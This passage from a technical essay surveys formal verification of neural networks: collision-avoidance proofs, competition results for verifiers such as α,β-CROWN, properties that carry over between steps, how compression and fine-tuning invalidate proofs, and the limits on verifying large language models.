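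Bak and Tran also proved that the system with rounded inputs avoids collisions if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof, which took 32 minutes, checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft approaching at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a collision can occur between checks. This gap doesn't cast doubt on the collisions Bak and Tran found, and they note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

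Progress since then has been slow. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe a competition in which four tools analysed 12 systems controlled by neural networks. They still call this kind of reasoning a key challenge. In one task, a car must keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. The following car's controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the starting speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second.

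This gap affects every route, because a corrector or constraint layer also guarantees only one output at a time. A designer can close it by choosing a property that carries over from one step to the next. Let $S$ be a set of states without collisions, and let $F(s,a)$ be the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. The property is

$$s\in S\;\Rightarrow\;F(s,f(s))\in S .$$

If the system starts in $S$, it is still in $S$ after every step. To rule out collisions between steps, the designer has to choose $S$ with enough distance to spare.

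Verifiers can check this property on small systems. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN settled all 12 queries of this kind, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. The networks had at most about 4,000 weights, and the systems had two to six state variables. A constraint layer can enforce the same property during use, as ShardNet does with its safe regions. Either way, the guarantee depends on how accurately $F$ describes the real system.

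### Rules that are wrong, incomplete or contradictory

A guaranteed network satisfies its rule even if the rule is a mistake. The second ACAS Xu property turned out to be too strict, and Katz and colleagues discovered this only because ordinary training had produced networks that violated it. If the developers had trained the networks to comply, every check would have passed and the mistake would have stayed hidden. Output correction makes such mistakes easier to notice, because the designer can record when the corrector intervenes and review those cases. With training or data editing, the designer can train an unconstrained network for comparison and examine where its outputs differ from those of the guaranteed one.

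Contradictions in the rules are easier to find, because a solver can search for an input that has no permitted output without analyzing the network. The self-correcting layer returns a warning at such an input, while HardNet's guarantee assumes that no such input exists.

Most networks cannot be given a complete specification. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) that aviation standards require a correct and complete specification for each component. For a network, the specification usually consists of examples, which cover only individual points. They therefore propose proving that the whole system is safe, by computing every state that the aircraft and the controller can reach together. "The aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" is much easier to write down than the right advice for every encounter.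 Their approach would close both this gap and the previous one, but only where someone can model the network's surroundings.

### Properties of what an image shows

No one can write "there is a pedestrian" as a list of inequalities on pixels. An alternative is to describe the images with a generator, a network that produces them from a few numbers with known meanings. In one group of queries from the 2025 competition, a generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two networks as one with five inputs: the distance and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Three verifiers settled all 21 queries, proving nine and finding counterexamples for 12.

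Researchers have used the same idea for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. Five verifiers proved 59 of the 60 queries about it and found a counterexample to the other. These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If a generator can't produce images of a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, the proof doesn't cover those images.

For text, the same competition represented each sentence as an embedding, a list of 30 numbers. The researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways, computed the embeddings, and drew the smallest box around them. The property to prove was that a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. One of the two classifiers recognised questions about whether the user was talking to a robot. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of 1,080 such properties and refuted the other 647. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence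 produces, and a new wording may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that computes the embeddings.

A designer can instead let another network define the input condition. If $g(x)$ is a pedestrian detector's score and $f(x)$ is the braking force, the rule could be

$$g(x)\ge0.5\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)\ge b .$$

A verifier can check both networks together, but the rule has no effect when the detector misses a pedestrian. The search may also return images that look like random noise to a person but get a high score from the detector.

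The same approach works with several concepts. The first network outputs whether there is a person, whether that person is on the road and how far away they are, and the second sets how hard to brake. The second network has only a few inputs with clear meanings, so any route can give it a full guarantee. The designer still has to measure the first network's error rate on real images.

Data editing has an advantage here because it needs no formula for the input condition. People can mark the pedestrians in each training image, and the designer can then correct the labels that break the rule. This doesn't guarantee that the trained network will follow the rule, but the rule concerns real pedestrians rather than a detector's output.

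### When the network changes

Developers often train a finished network further on new data (fine-tuning). They also compress networks by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation) or setting small weights to zero (pruning). Both change the weights, and a proof about the old weights doesn't cover the new ones. In the SMLE example, the repaired output layer computes $0.48z+0.04$, which is 1 at $z=2$. If quantisation rounds both numbers to the nearest multiple of 0.05, the layer computes $0.5z+0.05$ and returns 1.05, above the limit of 1.

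This affects weight repair and most methods that train until a verifier finds no violation. SMLE is a partial exception. Its proof doesn't involve the backbone, so a developer can fine-tune or compress the backbone without losing the guarantee, as long as the bounding models and output layer stay the same. DeepSaDe doesn't have this advantage, since its condition on the last layer depends on the range of values the earlier layers can produce.

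A monotone network with non-negative weights stays monotone in exact arithmetic after compression by pruning or ordinary rounding, because pruning sets weights to zero and rounding never makes a non-negative weight negative. Fine-tuning also preserves the guarantee if it keeps the weights non-negative.

For other networks, the developer can verify the new version from scratch or compare it with the old one. Murray mentions differential verification, which bounds the difference between a network's outputs and those of its compressed version over a whole region. Suppose a verifier has proved that the original network never recommends more than 9.8 milligrams, and that the compressed one never differs from it by more than 0.15. The compressed network then never recommends more than 9.95 milligrams, which is within a limit of 10. Current differential methods ignore rounding errors. They also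 require the original network's proven maximum to be below the limit, which is another reason not to train a network to stop exactly at its limit.

Constraint layers and correctors still guarantee the property after any change to the weights, as long as they stay attached. A proof about the weights is the better choice for a published network that others will use unchanged. The recipient can check that the file matches the verified version by comparing digital fingerprints. Neither approach protects against a user who wants to break the rule, because that user can detach the layer or corrector, or retrain the network.

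### How large a network can be

The 2025 competition gives a picture of what verifiers can handle. The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on five groups of queries.

| Task | Weights | Inputs that vary | Queries | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 39 | 23 |
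| Database searches and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 5 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on small networks. Reluplex took almost eight hours to prove the head-on rule for 42 networks. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of under two minutes per query. The largest networks in the table, with up to 37 million weights, perform tasks such as finding records in a database. They have at most 308 inputs, and their properties limit prediction errors or require monotonicity.

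When a network has thousands of inputs, the proofs cover only tiny regions. The indoor camera, for example, moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the photograph queries, left out those that a simpler method could already prove, so the 50 percent success rate understates what the verifier can do on that task.

Lipschitz-based certification works on much larger networks. Murray notes that researchers have applied it to models with billions of parameters. It requires only a bound on how strongly each layer can amplify a change, not a search for counterexamples. This bound can be very loose, and each certificate covers only small changes to one input.

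The methods that guarantee a property through training have mostly dealt with smaller problems. SMiLE's robustness rule covers every possible 784-pixel image, a far larger region than those in the competition, but the network only had to recognise zeros. The experiments with ART, DeepSaDe, SMLE and certified training used classifiers, regression models and controllers, not language models.

Language models are harder to verify, partly because they have so many possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different prompts of just 20 tokens. Language models also use the transformer architecture, which multiplies computed values by each other, and bounds on such products quickly become loose. The vision transformers in the 2025 competition had only two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights. The researchers who proposed them had kept them small and replaced one standard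 component to make verification easier.

Some guarantees are still possible for a language model without a proof about its weights. Constrained decoding guarantees a text format at any model size. A developer can also remove a token from the output layer so that no prompt can make the model produce it. But the model can still spell the same word with other tokens, so removing the token doesn't guarantee anything about the meaning of the text.

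Network size matters much less for correctors, constraint layers and SMLE's check. A natural next test for SMLE would be a large backbone with few inputs and a narrow last hidden layer. For networks with few inputs, a designer can also round the inputs to a grid, as Bak and Tran did, and run the network on every grid point. This proves a single-step property for a network of any size, as long as the deployed system rounds its inputs the same way and computes the same outputs as in the check.
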